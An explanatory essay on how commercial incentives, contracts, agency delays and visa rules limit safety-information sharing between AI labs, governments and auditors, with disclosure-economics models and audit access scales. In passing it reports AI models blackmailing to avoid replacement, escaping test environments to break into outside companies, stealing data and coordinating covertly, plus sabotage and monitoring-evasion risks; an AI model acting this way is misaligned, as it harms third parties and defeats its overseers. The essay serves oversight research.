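# How bureaucratic delay, misaligned incentives and visa barriers limit knowledge sharing between AI labs, governments and outside auditors

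## The safety information that labs hold and the channels it travels through

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, learn about the dangers of those models before anyone else does. Their staff test each new model, log what goes wrong in training and in use, and measure how well the safeguards work. Safety information is what a lab knows about its models' dangerous abilities, failures, incidents and safeguards. Governments want this information to protect the public, and so do outside auditors, the people and bodies independent of a lab who test its models or check its safety practices. Both depend on the lab for most of it, since the lab controls the models and the logs and employs the people who understand them. Commercial incentives, contract terms, slow agencies, official secrecy and immigration rules can each delay the information in reaching them.

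Many labs have published a safety framework, a policy for keeping catastrophic risks (biological weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control over an AI system) at an acceptable level. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, counted twelve companies with one by May 2025. They also point out that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its policy. Board members and employees on other projects have much the same difficulty.

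### Four types of information

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence a reviewer could ask for into structural, procedural, operational and technical information, and rate how confidential each item is.

Structural information, such as an organisation chart naming the executive who can block a release, describes how a company intends to govern safety. A company risks little by sharing it, but it is weak evidence of what the company does in practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four types and cites the 2017 breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax. Investigators found that Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies but had left known software flaws unpatched.

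Procedural information, such as test protocols, system documentation and approval emails, shows how a company puts its intentions into practice. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models for dangerous abilities, used this kind of material to review OpenAI's pre-release tests of the model gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had examined whether someone could retrain the model to reach dangerous capability thresholds. METR studied the method and made recommendations without using the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The material allowed METR to judge the design of the tests, though it had not run them itself.

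Operational information concerns what staff do in practice, and it comes from interviews, incident records and message threads. METR also reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model works covertly against the people who run it. Anthropic gave written answers and interviews and responded to a structured checklist, and METR rated where the evidence was strong and where it was limited. Some auditors value this type of information most. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026) that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said.

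Technical information comes from the models and the systems around them, and includes test results, system logs, code and weights. OpenAI, for example, let Apollo Research read the internal reasoning traces of the models o3 and o4-mini for a limited time and at a limited rate. Apollo is an evaluation organisation that looks for scheming, which is a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. Homewood and colleagues rate everything in this category as highly confidential except access through the ordinary programming interface, which the public also has.

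The evidence that best supports or refutes a safety claim thus tends to be the evidence that would harm a lab most if it leaked. But researchers disagree on some of the confidentiality ratings. Homewood and colleagues rate internal reports, including incident details, as low confidentiality, while Gomez and colleagues rate incident records as medium to high because they can expose weak controls and failed escalations. A lab and a regulator could therefore disagree in good faith about the confidentiality of the documents that the regulator is likely to request first.

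### Who needs it, and what they can do with it

The lab's managers need safety information to decide whether to release a model, postpone it or add safeguards, and they have more direct control over that decision than anyone else.

Outside auditors need enough information to test the lab's claims. METR and Apollo are the best-known evaluators, and others specialise further, such as Irregular, which assesses models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. An auditor can advise the lab, warn its board and, if its agreement with the lab allows, publish its findings, but it cannot stop a release.

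In the United States the main civilian tester is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with no permanent head. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was then called CAISI until autumn 2026. It concentrates on risks from cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Labs often supplied versions with reduced safeguards so that testers could see capabilities that safeguards might otherwise block. CAISSI can brief other agencies and give the lab feedback, which NIST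 hopes will drive "voluntary product improvements". Its published remit includes no power to block a release.

The United Kingdom's equivalent is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside government with more than 100 technical staff. By its own account, it tests leading models before release, informs British and allied policymakers and supports the labs' safety decisions. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) also lists national security partners as recipients of its information. UK AISI produces safety information too, though it depends on the labs' models to do so. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in late July 2026 the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents across 122 runs of cyber tests.

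The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator that needs evidence that labs comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks that include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The AI Office can do considerably more with a bad finding than CAISSI or UK AISI can, because it has legal powers over the companies.

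### Four channels

Most of what CAISI and UK AISI receive from labs before a model's release comes through voluntary agreements. NIST describes the leading companies as partners "on a voluntary basis". *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) observes that UK AISI relies on labs' goodwill and cannot compel them to share a model.

The newest American arrangement, Executive Order 14409, is also voluntary. Signed by President Trump in June 2026, it invites labs to give the government 30 days with certain models before "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the likely gaps: major labs may decline, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risk. The criteria are classified,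 and according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The White House finalised a framework for the scheme in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

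Contracts govern most of what auditors see beyond public material. The lab has a large part in writing the terms, which can oblige it to grant access and the auditor to stay silent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, find that labs usually grant access to non-public information through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A lab can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

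Legal duties bind a lab whether or not it wants to work with the auditor. The EU has gone furthest in imposing them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents (Article 91 of the AI Act), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of turnover or €15 million and that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

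The power to request information helps officials only if they know what to ask about. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Act's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, so the episode shows only how the EU learned of a serious incident without them.

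Britain has no comparable duty. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists things the UK lacks, including statutory access to models, safety evidence before release, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop.

Anyone can read public reports, but they often contain the least detail. They include the system cards that labs issue with new models, auditors' published reviews and governments' own assessments. Unless a law or contract requires a report, publishing one is voluntary, and the publisher chooses how much to include. Homewood and colleagues describe a range of disclosure, from nothing at all, to only a statement that a review took place, to a summary, to a detailed report with follow-up actions. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to boards and, in some cases, regulators, and a redacted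 version to the public.

Governments can also close this channel. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute listed a joint assessment with CAISI, its American counterpart, of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story.

### A finding three weeks before release

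In a hypothetical case, two testers at a lab switch off a new model's safeguards three weeks before its planned release and find that the model can break into a common type of hospital network without human help.

Before the finding can reach anyone outside the lab, the testers' managers will weigh the harm they expect from disclosing it, through lost trade secrets, lawsuits and damage to the lab's reputation. Homewood and colleagues warn that evidence that a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond appropriately may establish negligence in a later lawsuit. They add that employees may keep things from reviewers because they fear retaliation or breaching their confidentiality agreements. The finding may therefore never leave the lab, in which case nobody outside would know to ask about it.

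Suppose instead that, with eighteen days left, the lab lets its auditor examine the model but leaves the auditor to find the problem without help. The contract sets which risks the auditor may test, for how long, and at what depth, from sending questions and reading answers to inspecting the model's internals. An auditor who gets only the version with safeguards on may see it refuse every request and report nothing alarming. That finding would cover how the model responds to direct requests, but not what it can do.

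An auditor who finds a problem still has to report it to a client. Homewood and colleagues note that reviewers want to keep large clients, which can make their reviews overly positive. An auditor that depends on the lab for income or for access to the next model may soften "can break into hospital networks" in the first draft to "shows improved cyber capabilities" in the last.

Two weeks before the release, the lab tells CAISI and UK AISI. Officials at both want to repeat the test before they advise anyone, which takes skilled staff, computing capacity, a secure site and perhaps the agreement of other agencies. If this takes three weeks, they finish a week after the release. The 30-day window in the American order may not help, because it runs before trusted partners get the model, and they may already have it when the lab reports the finding. The order would help even less with a biological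 finding, because its threshold depends on cyber abilities.

Officials who confirm the finding may keep it to themselves. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and if officials classify a result, they cannot share it with a hospital's security team or with an auditor who might look for the same ability in a rival lab's model. Allied governments may receive only a summary or nothing at all.

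Each of these steps also needs particular people, who may not be allowed to take part. The specialist who could confirm the finding in two days may be a foreign researcher still waiting for a visa. Another may live nearby but lack the citizenship or security clearance the work requires. Under American export law, showing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which is known as a deemed export. A visa problem usually delays the finding, while a citizenship rule can permanently keep it from that expert.

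The public is informed last, on release day, perhaps by a paragraph in the system card. Some of the narrowing is legitimate, because a full account of the method would help attackers, but it is difficult to settle who should decide what to withhold. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the company with a right to publish. Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

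Only a legal duty could have forced the lab to share its finding in this case, and even legal duties work slowly unless they require the lab to report such a finding without being asked. Otherwise, the AI Office has to suspect something, send a request and wait for the reply.

The delays matter because a lab has more options before it releases a model. It can still postpone the launch, retrain the model, strengthen its safeguards or limit who gets access. Testing much earlier does not fully solve the problem, because labs keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The most useful evidence is therefore about a near-final version, and it has to arrive in the short period before release.

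A safety finding made after a model's release can limit further harm, but it is too late to affect the decision to release. A lab that runs the model on its own computers can still add safeguards or withdraw it. The Congressional Research Service notes, for example, that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. But a lab can't recall the copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. CAISI assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, after the Chinese company Z.ai had released it in June 2026.

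## Why labs hold safety information back

A lab that reveals a dangerous finding about its own model bears most of the losses, while others get most of the benefit. The disclosure cost is everything the lab expects to lose by revealing a fact, including through exposed trade secrets, lawsuits, damage to its reputation, weaker investor confidence, leaks and the advantage that a silent rival might gain. Economists worked out in the 1980s how such a cost affects what companies choose to reveal, and much of their reasoning applies to AI labs.

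### What a lab stands to lose

Evidence about safety often contains trade secrets, which lose their value once competitors learn them. For example, outsiders want to know how much AI speeds up a lab's own research, because a lab whose models improve very quickly has less time to check each one. But the data that would show this could also help a competitor speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to Anthropic's internal data. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

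Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even with only a model's ordinary programming interface, people can work out some of its characteristics, extract training data or train another model on its answers. Deeper access can also expose personal information.

Homewood and colleagues warned that written records can help prove negligence in a lawsuit. Suppose a lab's tests show that its chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. If a user is later harmed, test records that would otherwise suggest diligence show what the lab knew and when. Withholding the results gives the lab only partial protection, since plaintiffs in American civil cases can demand internal documents, but they are less likely to know what to ask for if the lab has not disclosed the results.

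A lab that reports alarming behaviour in its model attracts headlines, even if competitors' models behave the same way. Customers may leave and politicians may call for restrictions. Investors care about both, and about the revenue a lab loses if it postpones a release. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) notes that AI companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings. A listing also creates some pressure to disclose, because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about important risks.

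A lab willing to share information with an auditor may still worry that it will spread further. Reuters' sources say labs fear that auditors' staff working in the labs' offices could take proprietary information to rivals. Auditors take precautions against this. METR (2026), for example, sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Outsiders also target auditors. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and, in a later incident, probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

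How much a lab loses by publishing also depends on what other labs do. Suppose two labs find the same flaw in their models. If both publish, customers learn that the flaw is common, and neither lab loses much business to the other. If only one publishes, it looks like the more dangerous company, and its competitor sees its findings without sharing any. Both labs might prefer that everyone publish, yet each stays silent because it cannot count on the other to publish. They could agree to publish together, though that might raise antitrust questions.

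### Secrets that protect the public and secrets that protect the lab

Some secrecy protects people outside the lab. A report that explained how to get a model to help design a pathogen, or listed the exact prompts that defeat its safeguards, would help attackers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) separates information that could help malicious actors from information that is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

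A rough way to separate safety reasons for secrecy from commercial and legal ones is to ask whether a lab would still have a good reason to withhold a fact if it had no competitors and nobody could sue it. It would still have one for the steps in making a weapon, but probably not for the amount of computing power it used to train a model. The risk of misuse is a reason to keep those steps from the public, but not from a government specialist with the right clearance, who may need them to judge how serious the danger is. A lab can also usually say that a model has a dangerous ability without explaining how to use it.

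Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment is harder to classify. Information that speeds up other developers could cost Anthropic its lead. But if rapid AI progress is itself dangerous, as Dario Amodei has argued in calling on companies to "pace the frontier", withholding it might also protect the public. The chair of Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. In a reply of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), called the missing information "highly commercially sensitive" and said that it could accelerate other developers. White declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A lab has some reason to be careful with a committee that publishes its correspondence, as this one did with White's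 letter, but White did not offer a confidential briefing either.

Readers who see only the redacted version cannot tell which motive mattered more, but an auditor who has read the original is better able to judge. METR (2026) had the unredacted text when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and it assessed whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for the redactions.

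### Why silence should look bad

A lab with good safety results has a reason to publish them, so outsiders might suspect a lab that publishes nothing. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom formalized this reasoning for sellers who know the quality of their goods and buyers who do not. They assumed that sellers can stay silent but cannot lie, that disclosure is free, and that buyers know the seller has the information.

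To apply this to labs, suppose each has a safety quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If every lab is silent, outsiders will assume that each is average, at 0.5, so any lab above 0.5 can improve its standing by publishing. Once those labs publish, outsiders know that the silent ones lie below 0.5 and rate them at 0.25. Labs between 0.25 and 0.5 then gain by publishing, and outsiders lower their estimate of the labs still silent to 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a lab with a quality of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

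The same logic applies to vague statements, which a sceptical reader will interpret in the most worrying way the words allow. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its public risk report of August 2026, said AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In a private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up at just below two times. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. A reader who reasoned like Grossman and Milgrom would have guessed "just below two" from the public wording alone. Unravelling works only if people reason this way, and most probably do not when they read company reports.

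### How a disclosure cost keeps labs silent

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. To add this cost to the example above, call a lab's quality q and the cost of disclosure c. A lab that publishes gets q − c, while a silent lab gets whatever outsiders believe the average silent lab is worth.

Better labs gain more from publishing, so there is a cut-off, t, above which labs publish and below which they stay silent. The silent labs are spread evenly between 0 and t, so their average quality is t/2. A lab exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way, which means that:

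t − c = t/2

Rearranging gives t/2 = c, so t = 2c. Every lab with a quality below 2c stays silent, which is 20% of labs if c is 0.1 and 60% if c is 0.3. Once c reaches 0.5, even a perfect lab gains nothing by publishing, because it would be left with at most 0.5, the value outsiders assign to a lab they know nothing about.

Even fairly good labs can stay silent. When c is 0.3, a lab with a quality of 0.55 would end up with 0.25 if it published and 0.3 if it did not. It therefore stays silent, and outsiders treat it the same as a lab at 0.05, so silence no longer proves that the news is bad. As Christina Zhu explains in slides on Verrecchia's paper, investors cannot tell whether a company is withholding bad news or good news that is not good enough to justify the cost.

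If the cost of disclosure, c, falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the labs between 0.2 and 0.6 start to publish, but the bottom fifth stay silent. Laws that lower this cost might therefore bring out a good deal of information and still miss the labs that regulators worry about most.

The percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of how many real labs hide something, because c has no agreed measure. Verrecchia's model also assumes that disclosure costs the same whatever the news is. That may be roughly true of trade secrets, but an alarming result invites more lawsuits than a reassuring one, so disclosing the findings that matter most probably costs the most. Verrecchia's later survey of the field, *Essays on Disclosure* (2001), described the field's models as "highly stylized" and found no unifying theory behind them.

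### When outsiders cannot tell whether a lab has evidence

Companies may also stay silent when disclosure is free. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Ronald Dye, 1985) considers companies that may or may not have news. If outsiders cannot tell whether a company has news, one with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with none.

Suppose that three quarters of labs have tested their safety and a quarter have not, and that outsiders know these proportions but not which labs are which. The cut-off is then 1/3, so labs that have tested publish results above 1/3 and hide results below it. The untested quarter of labs have an average quality of 1/2. A third of the tested labs, or another quarter of all labs, hide their results, and their average quality is 1/6. Since the two groups are the same size, the average quality of all silent labs is 1/3, which equals the cut-off. Half of the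 silent labs are hiding a poor result, but outsiders cannot distinguish them from the labs that have not tested.

If 96% of labs had tested, and outsiders knew it, the cut-off would fall to one sixth. So it helps to know which tests a lab has run, even before anyone sees the results.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each participant could leave silently at any point before it approved non-public information for the report. METR says it allowed this partly because it needs good working relationships with labs. All four companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether another company began the process and dropped out, or why.

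Dye's reasoning extends to whether a lab will test at all. If testing were free and a lab could hide bad results without consequence, it would always test, since it could publish only the good ones. But it may choose not to test if merely having a bad result could hurt it, because the result might leak, surface in a lawsuit or oblige managers to delay a release.

Suppose outsiders expect no lab to test, so they value a silent lab at 0.5. A lab that tests in secret has an even chance of a result above 0.5. It would publish such a result, which would average 0.75, and gain 0.25 on average. With a lower result, it would stay silent and still be valued at 0.5. The average gain from testing is therefore 0.125. Let L be the lab's loss from having a bad result on file. Half of results are bad, so the average loss from testing is L/2. If L is more than 0.25, the lab is better off not testing. As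 long as no lab tests, outsiders have no reason to think worse of a lab for staying silent.

Real labs have strong reasons to test anyway, since they need to know whether their products work and do not want to cause a disaster. The incentive not to test probably matters most for tests that customers never ask about, such as tests of whether a model would sabotage the people who oversee it. A lab that skipped these tests would be hard to catch, because a decision not to test leaves little evidence.

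### What labs promised and what they negotiated

Amodei's September proposal would let outside evaluators publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets. To prevent leaks, the parties discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Another person, familiar with past dealings with the labs, told Reuters that information a lab considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

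Both labs had already made their public promises, but according to the sources in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), they still wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One source added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. With new firms, it said, it keeps a right to review and approve reports while they become familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. According to the company, it usually removes only confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

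The sources were anonymous and the negotiations were ongoing, so the labs may have asked for more than they expected to get. But the companies confirmed in their replies that Anthropic could withhold approval from some reports and that OpenAI could cut details from others. A general promise of independence has little downside for a lab until an evaluator wants to publish a particular fact.

Later events partly support both sides. Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early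 warning threshold, a conclusion Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. METR could also say publicly when redactions affected its conclusions. However, Anthropic controlled what evidence was published and removed most of the best evidence from METR's wider assessment, so readers could not check much of METR's reasoning.

### Bad news that labs published anyway

Some labs publish unflattering findings despite the disadvantages described above. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test to avoid being replaced. Other labs were publishing less at the time. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a "frontier" model, and that Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. One governance expert called Google's card "meager". So specialists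 treated silence as a bad sign, much as Grossman and Milgrom would predict, but their criticism did not get Google to publish its card on time.

A lab that publishes one bad result isn't necessarily open about everything. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British government's institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A lab might refuse like this because it has something to hide, or only because it thinks the test would cost too much.

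The July 2026 intrusions provide a better test, because the news was worse. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) counted the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic among the alarming developments that made AI safety an urgent policy fight in Washington. Goyal and colleagues note that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face triggered no mandatory reporting requirement. But Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity, so OpenAI could not count on the break-in staying secret.

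Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence of candour. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, when a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, report that the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and that nobody detected the intrusions at the time. Anthropic could probably have kept them quiet. It may have disclosed them to warn others or to protect a reputation for honesty. Disclosure may also have seemed less damaging because OpenAI had gone first, so Anthropic would not be the only lab with a rogue model in the news.

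Freedman and Hadfield, who support a bill to create licensed independent verifiers, give both companies credit but argue that the public cannot know what it has not been told. They are right that a few voluntary disclosures cannot show how often labs disclose, because nobody can count the incidents labs kept to themselves. Labs also cannot disclose incidents they have not noticed. Anthropic had records of its models' break-ins for months before a competitor's announcement prompted it to look.

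## How access terms limit what auditors can find

Outside investigators may find things that a lab has missed or kept quiet, but only where the lab lets them look. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to analyse what the models had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. According to Goyal and colleagues, they worked from seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI beforehand, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information. OpenAI also asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company's own report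 covered the period before the attack and the days after it.

The researchers still produced 91 pages on how the AI agents had coordinated the attack through a secret message board. But they could not rerun the model to see whether it would do the same thing, or whether different instructions would have stopped it. Because of the dates, they also could not judge independently whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings.

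Labs sometimes grant much more access. For a review that METR published in October 2026, OpenAI gave two researchers three weeks of deep access to test how it monitors its own AI agents.

### What each kind of access makes possible

An auditor with black-box access can send a model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This can be enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, since the auditor only has to get the model to demonstrate it. Showing that the model lacks the ability is much harder, because a different prompt might have revealed it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that black-box results are sensitive to the techniques an evaluator uses to draw an ability out.

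A lab can also limit how often an auditor queries the model and how much computing power the auditor can use. These limits matter most for rare behaviour. If a model sabotages 1% of its tasks, the chance that it behaves well in all of 300 independent tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who sees 300 clean tests can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, they would need about 30,000 clean tests.

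Auditors also need the right versions of the model, ideally including a "helpful-only" version that the lab has not trained to refuse harmful requests.

Grey-box access reveals some of what happens inside the model. It can include log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each word. If a model has a 2% chance of starting a dangerous answer, an auditor can read that figure instead of repeating the question until the answer appears. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, or training the model further on the auditor's own data. This may bring out an ability that safety training has hidden. Without fine-tuning access, an auditor cannot test how easily someone else could undo the model's safety training.

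White-box access lets auditors inspect the whole model, including its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) and its gradients (which measure how small changes would affect the output). *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. For example, a black-box tester would have to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave) by chance, while a tester with gradients can search for signs of it.

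Some conclusions depend more on documents than on the model. Without a lab's internal test results, an auditor cannot tell whether the lab published only the favorable ones. Labs sometimes offer an assurance instead. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance is useful, but an auditor cannot check it without seeing the results. Information about training data helps auditors choose which tests to run, because it suggests which dangerous abilities a model may have learned.

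Without interviews and records of past decisions, an auditor can describe a lab's rule that its safety team must approve each release but will struggle to tell whether the lab follows it.

Whatever access auditors get, they need time to use it. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can use existing tests to find obvious problems but usually cannot design new tests or repeat those that fail. A week of white-box access may be of little use to an auditor who needs most of it to set up the tools. However, giving auditors more time can delay the release, and the lab may change the model in the meantime.

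### Two scales for describing access

Labs, auditors and governments often use "access" to mean different things. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose three levels that combine access to the model with information about it.

At AL1, the auditor has black-box access and minimal information, such as a list of safeguards and yes-or-no statements about internal tests, which might suit a minor update. AL2 provides grey-box access and substantial information, including how the lab ran its tests and how well its filters perform, and might suit a model with a large jump in ability. AL3 provides white-box access and comprehensive information, including full internal test reports, and might suit a release decision that depends on the auditor's results. The levels are meant to make the EU code's requirement for "appropriate" access more specific.

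Brundage and colleagues start instead with how much confidence an audit should give. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to a whole company, because a lab can have one well-protected public model and a riskier one that only its staff use. The cost estimates below are theirs, and they call them loose.

| Level | Typical access and length | What the auditor can still miss | Estimated cost |
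|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Outputs from several versions of a model, some documents and interviews; weeks to a few months | Gaps between documents and practice, systems the lab does not mention, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Grey-box access, safety documents, decision records, interviews across the company; months | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
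| AAL-3 (high) | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring; several years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections; continuous | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor at AAL-1 might report that, in three weeks of testing through the programming interface, they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This finding is useful, but it depends on the lab having provided the right system and described it honestly. It also provides almost no evidence about the lab's other models.

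At AAL-4, an auditor might confirm that a lab has kept to agreed limits on training models for dangerous tasks, using methods meant to catch a lab that tries to cheat. Several independent teams would check the chips and logs and inspect buildings at short notice. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

The two scales do not match exactly. An AAL-1 audit includes access to logits, the raw scores behind a model's choice of words, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access. "Level 1 access" could therefore mean different things in different contracts.

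In practice, audits rank near the bottom of both scales. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only black-box access. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time but thought it might be ready by late 2027 if investment began soon.

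### How much access an audit needs

Deeper access does not help equally with every task. Goyal and colleagues measured the difference by training small neural networks, called probes, to stand in for auditors. They varied three resources:

- **Access (ℓ):** how far into the model the probe could see, from its final output to its innermost layers.
- **Data (n):** how many queries or responses the probe had to work with.
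- **Compute (p):** how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, the probe itself had.

The paper reports P(ℓ, n, p), the best score its probes achieved, for each combination of ℓ, n and p. If two combinations have the same score, a lab that refuses one resource could offer more of another and leave the auditor no worse off. If extra access does not change P, the auditor gains nothing from it. These results are experimental, and the paper does not prove in general how much access an audit needs.

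The first task, for which the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, was to estimate the average difference in how a model treats two groups of people. With larger probes, using more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference is in the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor already sees.

The second task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different one. The score is the probability that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Probes with access to only the model's final prediction scored about 0.5, however much data and compute they had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and access to all the hidden layers added about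 another 0.11, but this raised the average to only about 0.7.

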